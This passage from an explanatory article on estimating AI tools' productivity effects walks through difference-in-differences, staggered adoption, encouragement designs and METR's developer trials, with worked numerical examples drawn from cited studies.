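Comparing the two groups in March gives an effect of 15 − 9 = 6. Comparing adopters with their own past gives 15 − 10 = 5, and difference-in-differences subtracts the non-adopters' rise of 1 to give 5 − 1 = 4. Each estimate is closer to the true effect of 2, but the last is still twice as large. It is off by 2 because the adopters' output would have risen by 3 without AI, while the non-adopters' rose by only 1.

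Researchers often look for such problems with an event study, which estimates the difference between the groups in each month before and after adoption. If adopters were already improving faster than non-adopters before adoption, the parallel trends assumption is doubtful. In the example, adopters lead by 2 in both January and February, so the data pass the test even though the assumption is false.

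The error can also hide a benefit. If the project were unusually hard, the adopters' output might have fallen to 8 without AI, and AI might have brought it back to 10. Difference-in-differences would then give 0 − 1 = −1, although AI added 2. People who adopt after an unusually bad month create another problem, because they would probably have recovered anyway. Economists call this pattern in job training the Ashenfelter dip, and LaLonde tried to allow for it in some of his models.

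In most workplaces, people adopt AI tools at different times. A staggered design aligns each person's record to their own adoption date and compares it with the records of people whose AI use did not change at that point. Researchers can combine this with matching, as *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) did for open-source projects that adopted coding agents.

Staggered designs can give misleading results if they use earlier adopters as a comparison for later ones. Suppose an early adopter completes 2 more tasks a week than before adoption in the first month and, with practice, 4 more in the second. A colleague adopts in that second month and also completes 2 more than before. Both improved by 2 from the first month to the second, so the comparison suggests that AI had no effect on the colleague. Newer estimators avoid this by comparing adopters only with people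 who have not yet adopted, but fewer of those people remain as a tool spreads.

### When the employer sets the timing

Parallel trends is easier to believe when workers cannot choose their own start date. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers, mostly in the Philippines, at a large software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Workers needed a three-hour training session before they could use it, and only two trainers ran the sessions. Managers also tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not face long waits. Partly because of this training schedule, colleagues doing the same job got the assistant in different months.

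In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers chose which agents got the AI assistant first, and they did not choose at random. Agents who later received it were already resolving 2.0 customer problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never did. With the assistant, the first group resolved 2.5, so a raw comparison between the groups would put its effect at 0.8 more problems an hour. After adjusting for month and location, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.47, or 24%. When they also compared agents with their own past and adjusted for experience, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%, which is their main result.

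They ran two further checks on the managers' choices. In the first, they predicted when an agent would get the assistant from the date when the first person on that agent's team got it. This reduces the influence of managers' choices within a team, but not the influence of the order in which teams started. The estimated effects on chat length and on chats handled per hour barely changed, while the effect on problems resolved per hour rose from 0.30 to 0.55. There was therefore no sign that favoritism toward strong agents had inflated the main result, but the gap between the two estimates makes the size of the effect less certain.

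The second check used a small randomized pilot that the company had run with about 50 agents. The researchers had no information on the pilot's control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else who lacked the assistant, and found similar gains. But random assignment made the treated agents comparable only with the other agents in the pilot, so this check is weaker than a real trial.

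The 15% is the effect of having access to the assistant, because agents could ignore any suggestion. The researchers counted all of an agent's chats once the assistant was available, so agents' choice of which chats to use it for doesn't bias the estimate.

### When workers choose the timing

Engineers at Microsoft decided for themselves when to start using two command-line AI coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that adopters of either agent merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The engineers already had other forms of Copilot, so this is the gain from adding an agent to existing AI tools.

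The researchers defined adopters as engineers who used either agent between January 5 and 11, 2026. They took a sample of engineers who never used either one, split it at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's average merged pull requests per day. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the adopters' daily output from the ten groups' output, using 461 days of data from before January 5. They applied the model to the next 115 days and compared its predictions with what the adopters actually merged.

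This method needs a looser version of parallel trends. The relationship between adopters' and non-adopters' outputs must stay the same, but the two groups need not change by the same amount. The researchers tested this by pretending that the agents had arrived on October 6, 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval of −10.6% to 8.6%, which is good evidence that adopters were not already pulling ahead in the fall. The test can't show whether they began busier projects in January, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may bias their estimate.

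The comparison group may also be biased, because the researchers had to define it by later behavior. An engineer who stopped coding in February had little reason to try an agent, so they were more likely to be counted as someone who never used one. Including such engineers would lower the predicted output and make the agents look more useful. The size of this bias is unknown, but people who coded more beforehand were more likely to adopt. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none.

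Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. This comparison removes stable differences between people, but weeks of leave can still inflate the association because engineers on leave use no AI and merge little or nothing. Adjusting for the calendar week accounts only for holidays that engineers share. The researchers treat the result as an association, partly because weeks of heavy use may contain easier tasks.

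The choice of statistical method can matter as much as the choice of comparison group. At the company that had told its engineers to double their pull requests, He and colleagues estimated the effect of adopting AI in several ways:

| Method | Estimate in log points | Approximate rise in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Own past, with one adjustment for the period after the target | 0.354 | 42% |
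| The same method, using adopters only | 0.369 | 45% |
| Own past, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | 0.162 (not significant) | 18% |
| Borusyak and colleagues' estimator | 0.132 (p < 0.10) | 14% |

The last two methods compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted. He and colleagues give the uncertainty as 0.13 to 0.35 log points. In early 2026, output rose steeply among both adopters and non-adopters across the company. The stricter methods assume this shared rise would have happened anyway, which He and colleagues think understates a benefit that grows with use. Some supposed non-adopters also used AI, so AI may have caused part of the shared rise. When the researchers reclassified developers who had submitted work labeled as AI-made, the first method's estimate rose from 42% to 51%. But the shared rise may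 also have had other causes, and the data are not enough to determine how much of it was due to AI.

The event study by He and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before adoption. That test would miss a change that began with adoption itself, so they also checked whether adopters had started working more. Extra working days could explain up to a third of the initial jump in output. Their preferred overall estimate, a gain of about 46%, also includes growth in output as use accumulated. They are more cautious about that part because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster.

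In December 2023 the data provider FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform at no extra cost to subscribers. FactSet set the launch date, but financial analysts chose whether to use the assistant. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after the launch. They could not see who used the assistant. After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources and covered 24% more topics, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts.

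The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% over the same period, so the reports in that group may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. To address this, Xue and colleagues weighted the two sets of reports to make them alike on measured traits and compared reports by the same analyst. They also ran placebo tests on three rival data providers and found no similar change there. They concede that they "cannot completely rule out all forms of endogenous selection", and describe their estimates as associations that plausibly reflect a causal effect.

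The concession matters for their finding on accuracy. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts in one day. The researchers argue that AI gave these analysts more information than they had time to process. But analysts may have begun using FactSet more when they were rushed, and rushed forecasts would be worse with or without AI. A machine-learning model that used the same information did not become less accurate. This makes it less likely that the companies had become harder to forecast, but it does not rule out that the analysts were more rushed.

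Xue and colleagues call their estimates for report content a conservative lower bound because some of the comparison reports probably involved other AI tools, which would make the measured effect too small. But selection could make it too large, so the estimates are a lower bound only if selection is negligible.

### When firms choose the timing

Researchers can avoid bias from individual workers' choices by comparing whole firms. Chen and Stratton (2026) did this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Once a firm adopted a tool, they included all of its engineers, whether or not each one used it. Adopting AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. For earlier AI assistants, which mostly suggested code, the gains were 5% and 12%, and neither was statistically significant.

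This design assumes that early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that firms adopt at different times largely because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. This is plausible for how long the process takes, but managers also decide when to begin it and how hard to push. A firm about to launch a large product might begin sooner and push harder, which would be the busy-project problem at the firm level.

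*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares firms by the date of their software review instead of the date they adopted GitHub Copilot. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one. Comparing firms by review date removes bias from any choices they made after the review. It still assumes that firms with earlier reviews were not already going to grow faster.

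Chen and Stratton also measured finished work, and found no significant increase in the number of software tasks that firms completed after adopting agents. They could rule out a rise of more than 12%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but released only 30% more software than developers who did not. Selection could inflate both figures, but it does not easily explain the gap between them, because people who were already more productive should also have released more software. Both studies suggest that even an unbiased estimate of the increase in pull requests would overstate the gain in finished software.

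### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Researchers can't prove parallel trends or unconfoundedness, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to erase a result. People who know the workplace can then judge whether a failure that large is plausible. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) develops a formal version and applies it to LaLonde's data, where the experiment provides a benchmark.

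If the agents had no effect at Microsoft, something else would have to explain why adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the model predicted. That other cause would have to begin around the second week of January and last 16 weeks on average. An increase of 14.5% from such a cause would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

Suppose that starting a busy project doubles an engineer's output for the whole period, and that no one in the comparison group started one. For busy projects to explain the whole gain, 24% of adopters would have had to start one in the week they adopted. If a busy project raises output by only half, the figure is 48%. It seems unlikely that so many adopters started a project that week, but busy projects could easily account for part of the gain.

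The October placebo test, whose interval had an upper end of 8.6%, gives a rough idea of a more realistic error. If a hidden boost of that size had coincided with adoption, the effect of the agents would be a gain of about 14% (1.24 / 1.086 = 1.14). The error could be larger, because January may have brought larger changes than October did.

The lowest estimate from He et al., a 14% gain, is easier to overturn. Active developers averaged about 21 pull requests a month before the company announced its target, so this is a gain of about three a month. A modest change in workload at the time of adoption could produce that increase, and the estimate was not significant at the 5% level.

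## What does randomly offering a tool reveal?

A company that cannot make its staff use an AI tool can still offer it to a randomly chosen group of them. In this encouragement design, someone about to start a busy project is no more likely than anyone else to get the offer, so the comparison between staff with and without the offer does not depend on parallel trends.

Researchers have a computer randomly pick which participants get the offer. They record who uses the tool in both groups, including people who found it on their own. They then compare the average output of everyone who got the offer with that of everyone who did not. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect.

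The comparison includes people who were offered the tool but ignored it. Dropping them would reintroduce self-selection bias, because the offered group would contain only willing users while the other group would still contain both willing and unwilling people.

Suppose a company offers free licences for an AI tool to a random half of its 2,000 workers. Of the workers with an offer, 60% use the tool, compared with 20% of the workers without one, who pay for it themselves. Workers with an offer finish an average of 10.8 tasks a week and the others finish 10, so the intention-to-treat effect is 0.8 tasks a week. A manager deciding whether to offer everyone a licence needs this figure. It understates the tool's effect on people who use it because of the offer, since it averages their gain over many others whose behavior did not change.

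### From the effect of the offer to the effect of use

Statisticians sort participants by what they would do with and without the offer. Always-takers would use the tool in both cases and never-takers in neither. Compliers use it only if they get the offer. The invented company might look like this:

| Type of worker | Share | Tasks a week without AI | Tasks a week with AI | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
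| Always-takers | 20% | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Compliers | 40% | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Never-takers | 40% | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

Random assignment puts the same mix of workers in each half of the company, apart from chance differences. With the offer, average output is 0.2 × 14 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.8. Without it, the compliers work by hand and everyone else's output is the same, so the average is 0.2 × 14 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.

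Let Z be 1 for people who get the offer and 0 for everyone else. As before, Y is output and D is 1 for people who use the tool. Then:

E[Y|Z=1] − E[Y|Z=0] = share of compliers × effect on compliers

E[D|Z=1] − E[D|Z=0] = share of compliers

Dividing the difference in output by the difference in use leaves the effect on compliers:

effect on compliers = 0.8 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 2 tasks a week

Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate, with the offer as the instrument, and call the result a local average treatment effect. Directly comparing users with non-users among the workers who were offered the tool would have given a gap of about 4.7 tasks, more than twice the estimated effect.

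Researchers can't identify individual compliers, because a worker who got the offer and uses the tool may be a complier or an always-taker. But they can work out some averages for compliers as a group. Non-users who got the offer are all never-takers, and they finish 8 tasks on average. Non-users who didn't get the offer are half never-takers and half compliers, and they average 9, so compliers average 10 without AI. The same calculation gives the compliers' average age or experience, which helps a reader judge how unusual they are.

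### Compliers, enthusiasts and holdouts

Compliers are the people who use the tool only if they are offered it. The offer changes nothing for always-takers, who already use the tool, or for never-takers, who turn it down. In the example, the average effect is 1.6 tasks across the whole company and 3 tasks among always-takers, but the experiment can't recover either number. The company would have seen the same data if the always-takers had gained nothing from AI and would have finished 14 tasks by hand.

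Who counts as a complier also depends on the offer. An email reaches only people who read their email, while a training day and a persistent manager will win over some who don't. The effect on compliers can therefore be higher or lower than the average effect, as Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. (This is Kevin Zheyuan Cui, not the Cui who studied Freelancer.com.) The effect on compliers will be higher if the people with the most to gain are the most responsive, such as junior developers who read every message, and lower if the most responsive people write little code and so have little to gain.

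The group also changes as a tool spreads. Many people whom an email would have persuaded to use AI in 2022 now use it without being asked, so an email sent today would have to persuade more reluctant people.

The one exception to the rule about enthusiasts is when people can't get the tool without an offer. Even the keenest can then use it only if they are offered it, which makes them compliers. The effect on compliers is then the effect on everyone who takes up the offer. Early trials of AI tools came close to this because few people had access to anything similar.

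### When the offer has effects of its own

The division is valid only if the offer changes outcomes solely by changing who uses the tool. Suppose the invented company's offer comes with a training session on planning, which raises the output of everyone who receives the offer by 0.2 tasks, whether or not they use the AI. The difference between the groups becomes 1 task, and dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5 instead of 2. The error equals the offer's own effect divided by the difference in use, so it is larger when the offer changes use less. If the offer had raised use by only 10 percentage points, the same training session would have added 2 tasks to the estimate.

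Many people who are randomly offered a tool may not use it. In a trial reported in *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 3,581 students in a free online programming course access to GPT-4 through a chat page on the course site, while 2,250 others went without. An email told the students with access about the page. The introductory text said GPT-4 could make programming easier and answer questions at once, but warned of false answers, possible harm to their learning and unsettling replies. Only 14.2% of students with access used it before an optional four-hour exam the following week.

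The offer made students less likely to take the exam. Of those with access, 44.1% took it, compared with 48.4% of the others, a fall of 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9). Homework completion fell by a similar amount. Both declines were unexpected because other new features announced in the same way had made students in this course more active.

If the offer had affected only the 14.2% who used GPT-4, GPT-4 would have had to cut their exam participation by 4.3 / 0.142, or about 30 points, to account for the entire fall. Since 62% of them did take the exam, about 93% would have taken it without GPT-4, almost twice the rate in the control group. Yet they looked much like the other students in age, coding experience and application scores. A far more likely explanation is that the announcement put off some students who never opened the chat page. Perhaps the warnings discouraged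 them, or the news that a machine could write their programs made the course seem less worthwhile.

Nie and colleagues reached a more favorable result for the students who used GPT-4, estimating that it raised their exam scores by 6.8 percentage points. The raw scores barely differed, averaging 87.0 among exam-takers with access and 86.1 among those without. The estimate is also harder to trust than one for participation, because students chose whether to take the exam as well as whether to use GPT-4. If the announcement mostly drove away weaker students, those who remained would have scored higher even if nobody had learned more.

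The trial found a probable harm from offering the tool and a possible benefit from using it. A university deciding whether to announce a chatbot to a whole course should give more weight to the harm, because that estimate comes directly from the randomization. The harm might not occur everywhere, though. Among 180 students from the least developed countries, 42.3% of those with access took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests run.

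An offer can also drive people away from the tool. If a company announces its AI licences with a reminder that it monitors their use, a few workers who had been using AI on their own might stop. Statisticians call these workers defiers. Suppose an offer brings in 50% of workers, who gain 2 tasks each, and drives out 10%, who each lose the 4 tasks AI had been adding. Average output rises by 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 tasks per worker and use rises by 40 percentage points, so the estimated effect is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 tasks, which is less than AI adds for either group. Nie and colleagues did not have this problem with their chat page, because students without an offer could not use it.

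### Spillovers and contamination

The method also assumes that one person's offer doesn't affect anyone else. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that first use of command-line coding agents among engineers at Microsoft spread mainly through social networks. In such a workplace, offering the tool to one engineer may well lead a colleague to use it too.

A tool can affect the output of workers who were not offered it, even if its use does not spread to them. If each worker without an offer completed 0.2 fewer tasks because they had to review the extra code, the gap between the groups in the example would widen from 0.8 to 1 and the estimate would rise from 2 to 2.5, even though the company as a whole would have gained less. Researchers can reduce the problem by randomizing whole teams, so that people who review each other's code are in the same group. This makes the estimate less precise, because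 a study has fewer teams than people. The tool may also still spread between teams.

Contamination occurs when people assigned to work without the AI tool use it anyway, which makes the two groups more alike. An encouragement design does not forbid anyone to use the tool, but use by people without an offer has the same effect. Suppose a cheap new chatbot comes out and use among workers without an offer rises from 20% to 50%, while use among those with an offer stays at 60%. The offer now changes the behavior of only 10% of workers, instead of 40%. If those workers still gain 2 tasks each, the intention-to-treat effect falls from 0.8 to 0.2 tasks per worker. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that AI had become less useful.

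Dividing by the difference in use corrects for this, because 0.2 / 0.1 is still 2. But the researchers have to know about the extra use. If the company's logs miss personal accounts and still show 20%, the researchers will divide by 0.4 and get 0.5, a quarter of the true effect. The logs that He and colleagues used had gaps like this.

Contamination also means that a trial needs many more participants. If it shrinks the difference between the groups to a quarter of its size, researchers need about sixteen times as many participants to measure that difference with the same relative precision.

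### Three trials with software developers

Even a large trial can be imprecise if the offer changes too few people's behavior. Cui and colleagues analyzed three trials of GitHub Copilot that companies ran in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Microsoft emailed sign-up invitations to a random half of 1,746 developers. Accenture did the same for about 60% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia, and added a training session and encouragement from managers. A large, unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order over about six weeks.

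At Microsoft, 8.5% of invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. After the company sent two reminders in February 2023, five months into the trial, the figure rose to 42.5%. By April, developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for Copilot, so Microsoft ended the trial early and gave them access. The two groups had differed substantially in Copilot use for only a couple of months. At Accenture, take-up leveled off at just over 60%.

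Slow take-up made the estimated effect on compliers less precise in the weeks before the control groups got access. Over that period at Microsoft, the invitation raised the number of pull requests by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The estimated effect on compliers was 22%, with a standard error of 22 points. These figures imply that average use differed by only about 18 points between the invited and control groups, so dividing by that difference multiplied the estimate and its error by more than five. At Accenture the difference was about 50 points, so dividing by it only doubled them. Accenture's trial had less than a fifth as many developers as Microsoft's but measured the effect on compliers slightly more precisely.

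For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues also used data from after the control groups got access, and gave more weight to weeks when the groups differed more in their use of the tool. For comparison, they estimated the effect by difference-in-differences, without relying on the random offers.

| Company | Gain in pull requests, using the random offer | Standard error | Gain by difference-in-differences |
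|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 13 points | 8% |
| Accenture | 18% | 19 points | 53% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54% | 43 points | 2% |
| Combined | 26% | 10 points | 6% |

The combined gain of 26% has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%, and Microsoft accounts for nearly two-thirds of the weight in that estimate. If only the weeks before the control groups had access are counted, the combined gain for Microsoft and Accenture is 20%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial when layoffs removed 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

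Including the later weeks makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes it somewhat less plausible that the offer works only through use. The researchers counted developers as users from the day they first tried Copilot, even if they later gave it up. By late 2023, many developers in both groups had adopted it, but those invited early had been practicing for longer. If practice helps, the invitation could raise output in a way that adoption status alone does not measure.

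Even so, these trials allow a rare direct check on non-randomized methods. Difference-in-differences gave a much smaller effect than the random offer at Microsoft and a much larger one at Accenture. Cui and colleagues suggest that selection may have run in opposite directions at the two firms. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure, since each gap is less than two standard errors of the experimental estimate.

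There is also weak evidence of selection on gain at Microsoft, meaning that the developers who gained most from Copilot were also the keenest to use it. By the end of the study period, 82% of newer employees had adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving ones. The estimated gain in pull requests was 39% for newer employees and 13% for longer-serving ones. Differences that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21).

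### Anthropic's trial with social scientists

The baseline survey of social scientists described earlier was the first stage of a randomized trial, and Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the outcome. Anthropic recruited 1,208 eligible quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada, according to the news report *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026). It followed the 248 who already used coding agents regularly as a separate group of early adopters and randomized the other 960. Of those, 400 received two months of Claude Max, a paid plan worth about $200 that includes Claude Code, and 560 served as controls. All of them were free to use other AI tools.

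Anthropic surveyed the participants again after three and six months. In the final survey, 82% of the group with free access and 79% of the controls responded, so unequal dropout is unlikely to explain much of the result.

| Outcome | Free access compared with controls | Early adopters compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers | 3.5% more submitted or posted (95% interval −6.4% to 14.5%) | 27% more posted |
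| Quality, as graded by an AI model | About the same | 0.28 standard deviations higher |

Randomly assigned access to coding agents led to more projects, but no clear increase in papers and no improvement in quality. Looking only at early adopters would have suggested that the agents increased the number of papers by about a quarter and made them better. The obvious explanation for the difference is that early adopters were already more productive, or had more money or easier problems to work on.

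The size of the two project figures supports this. Free access produced 14/24, or about 58%, of the early adopters' lead in projects. If coding agents had caused the early adopters' whole lead in both projects and papers, and the trial's effect was smaller only because some people ignored the offer, free access should also have produced about 58% of the lead in papers. That is a rise of about 16%, just above the top of the trial's interval. This is a rough check, because the project figures are uncertain too and a paper takes much longer to finish than a project takes to start.

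The gap between 27% and 3.5% doesn't measure selection bias, because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 27% is the difference between regular users and people who had not adopted coding agents. The 3.5% is an average over everyone who got free access, including anyone who hardly used it, and some of the controls took up coding agents on their own. If free access raised regular use by 50 percentage points and using an agent raised the number of papers by 27%, we would expect the trial to find an increase of 13.5%, which is within its interval.

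The two comparisons also involve different people, periods and tools. Early adopters may have taken up coding agents because the agents suited their work unusually well. If so, part of their larger lead would be a real effect that non-adopters could not expect to share. Early adopters had also started before the trial and could continue throughout it, while the others had two months of free access. Not all early adopters used the product that the trial gave away. In the baseline survey, Anthropic found that 86% of regular users of coding agents used Claude Code and 31% used Codex, a rival from OpenAI, with some using both.

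Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the trial, supplied the accounts and used one of its own models to grade the papers. It registered the outcomes in advance, which limits the scope for picking favorable ones, and the result for papers does little to promote its product. The increase in projects deserves more caution because participants reported their own projects and knew whether they had received a free account. Someone keen on a new tool may be quicker to count a half-formed idea as a project.

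With 14% as the effect of the offer, it is tempting to divide by the difference in use to find the effect on compliers. The survey asked which research tasks people used AI for, and free access made only a modest difference to the answers:

| Task | Used AI for it, with free access | Used AI for it, controls | Difference | 14% divided by the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% | 9 points | 156% |
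| Analysis | 42% | 35% | 7 points | 200% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% | 11 points | 127% |

Taken literally, the last column would mean that compliers more than doubled the number of projects they started, and by a different amount depending on the question. The division fails because the answers do not capture everything the offer changed. A political scientist who used to paste code into a chatbot, and who now hands the whole analysis to Claude Code, uses AI for analysis in both cases. Free access could have helped this person start another project without changing the answer. The benefit would then count toward the 14% but not toward the difference in use, so the result would be too high.

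Payments are no better as a measure of use. After the free months, 31% of the group with free access paid for Claude Max, compared with 14% of the controls. Dividing by that 17-point difference would give an effect of 82%, but it would count everyone who used Claude Code only during the free months as never having used it, and would ignore anyone who switched to a rival agent.

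## What happens to a randomized trial when people refuse to work without AI?

Some trials only offer participants an AI tool, which they are free to ignore. A stricter trial forbids AI for part of the work, so it needs people willing to go without it. METR ran two such trials with software developers. Most participants in the first accepted this condition, but by the second, so many developers objected to it that METR considered the result an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping them.

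### Sixteen developers in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

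Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, so differences between keen and reluctant users could not explain the result. Developers also could not save AI for the tasks it suited best, because they had written their lists before the coin toss. They could still choose not to use AI when it was allowed, and in the screen recordings that the researchers checked, they did not prompt an AI model in 16% of those tasks. They used AI in only 3 of the 54 checked recordings of tasks where it was forbidden.

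The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. They mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were early 2025 tools, so the 19% figure is now dated. Their mistake about their own speed matters more here because it affects how to interpret the refusals in the second trial.

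Becker and colleagues warned that developers who relied heavily on AI might have stayed away because they did not want to lose it for half their tasks, which would leave a sample less skilled at using it. Nobody raised this objection during recruitment, but after the trial one participant told the researchers that they would probably not join another one for this reason.

The task lists were also selective, because the researchers asked for tasks of no more than two hours. One developer described the result as ordinary work "sampled from the small end". Small, well-defined tasks are easier for AI, but they are also easier for an expert working alone, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

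Attrition was low. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because a task had turned out to be too hard, and told the researchers that the coin toss had not influenced these decisions. Among developers who finished every assigned task, AI increased the time tasks took by 21%, close to the main result.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reproduced METR's 19% slowdown from the public data and then tried other methods. METR's method gives every task equal weight, regardless of length. When Lijo estimated the change in total hours instead, AI added 24%. With a method designed for small numbers of participants, the interval around the original 19% ran from −0.2% to 41.6%, so it just included zero.

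Lijo also calculated the share of tasks on which AI could have saved time. Because developers did each task under only one condition, the data are compatible with any share from 3% to 82%. AI may therefore have saved time on most tasks and still raised the average time, if it added a lot of time to the rest.

### Fifty-seven developers in late 2025

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR started in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and less mature than those in the first trial. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

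The results below are changes in the time a task took, so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time would let a developer finish about 22% more tasks an hour (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22), but both intervals from the second trial include zero. The estimate also depends on the method. Lijo estimated a 25% cut in total hours for the returning developers, but drew no conclusion from it because there were so few of them and because of the selection problems.

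The first two rows, a 19% loss and an 18% gain less than a year later, are hard to compare because only 10 of the original 16 developers took part again, for a third of the pay and with different tasks. The tools had certainly improved, and METR (2026) thinks that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. If the other six stayed away because AI had become too useful to give up, the returning developers' results would understate the improvement.

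More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial said they wanted to help, "but also I really like using AI!" The lower pay probably contributed to the refusals, but METR attributes most of the increase to higher expectations of AI.

Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This range counts a developer who withheld one task in fifty the same as one who withheld half, so it doesn't show what share of tasks was withheld.

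One new participant told METR that their choice of tasks was "heavily biased". They avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, because they dreaded being randomly assigned to do them without AI. Another participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

### How withheld tasks change the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven would take 9 hours each and three would take 2 hours each. The developer is unwilling to do those three without AI and submits only the other seven to the trial.

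The trial correctly finds that AI saves 10% on the seven tasks it covers, which each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it. The trial leaves out the three tasks that people refuse to do without AI, which would each take 10 hours without it and 2 with it. All ten tasks would take 100 hours without AI and 7 × 9 + 3 × 2 = 69 hours with it, a saving of 31%.

The overall saving is an average of the savings on submitted and withheld tasks, weighted by the hours that each group would take without AI:

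overall saving = share submitted × saving on submitted tasks + share withheld × saving on withheld tasks

In the example, this is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. Long tasks count for more. If the developer had withheld only one task, which AI cut from 20 hours to 2, the trial would still find a 10% saving. The true saving over all eight tasks would be 28%, because the total would fall from 90 hours to 65.

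The same calculation applies to developers who refuse to join, however honestly the others list their tasks.

### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. This would follow if the missing tasks and people had larger gains than those in the trial. But METR knows only that developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* larger gains, and in the first trial developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. If the three withheld tasks in the example would take 9.5 hours with AI, the overall saving would be 8.5%, and the trial's 10% would be too high.

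However, developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them and still be right about which tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer overestimates every saving by 40 percentage points. They expect savings of 50% on the tasks they submit and 90% on those they withhold, when the real savings are 10% and 50%. AI still saves more on the withheld tasks, so METR's conclusion would hold. It would fail only if developers overestimated the savings on withheld tasks by so much more that the real savings were no larger than on submitted tasks.

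The first trial offers some evidence that developers can tell which tasks suit AI. Developers told Becker and colleagues that AI was most useful for unfamiliar work, and the measured slowdown was indeed larger on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. The researchers call this moderate evidence, and they had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for a similar pattern in the second trial. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This suggests that the forecasts had some predictive value. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it seemed to produce a larger difference, and gave no margins of error.

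These figures help show how much the withheld tasks might matter. The table applies the formula above to TFD's 6%, treating the 6% as a saving in total hours, which is only roughly right.

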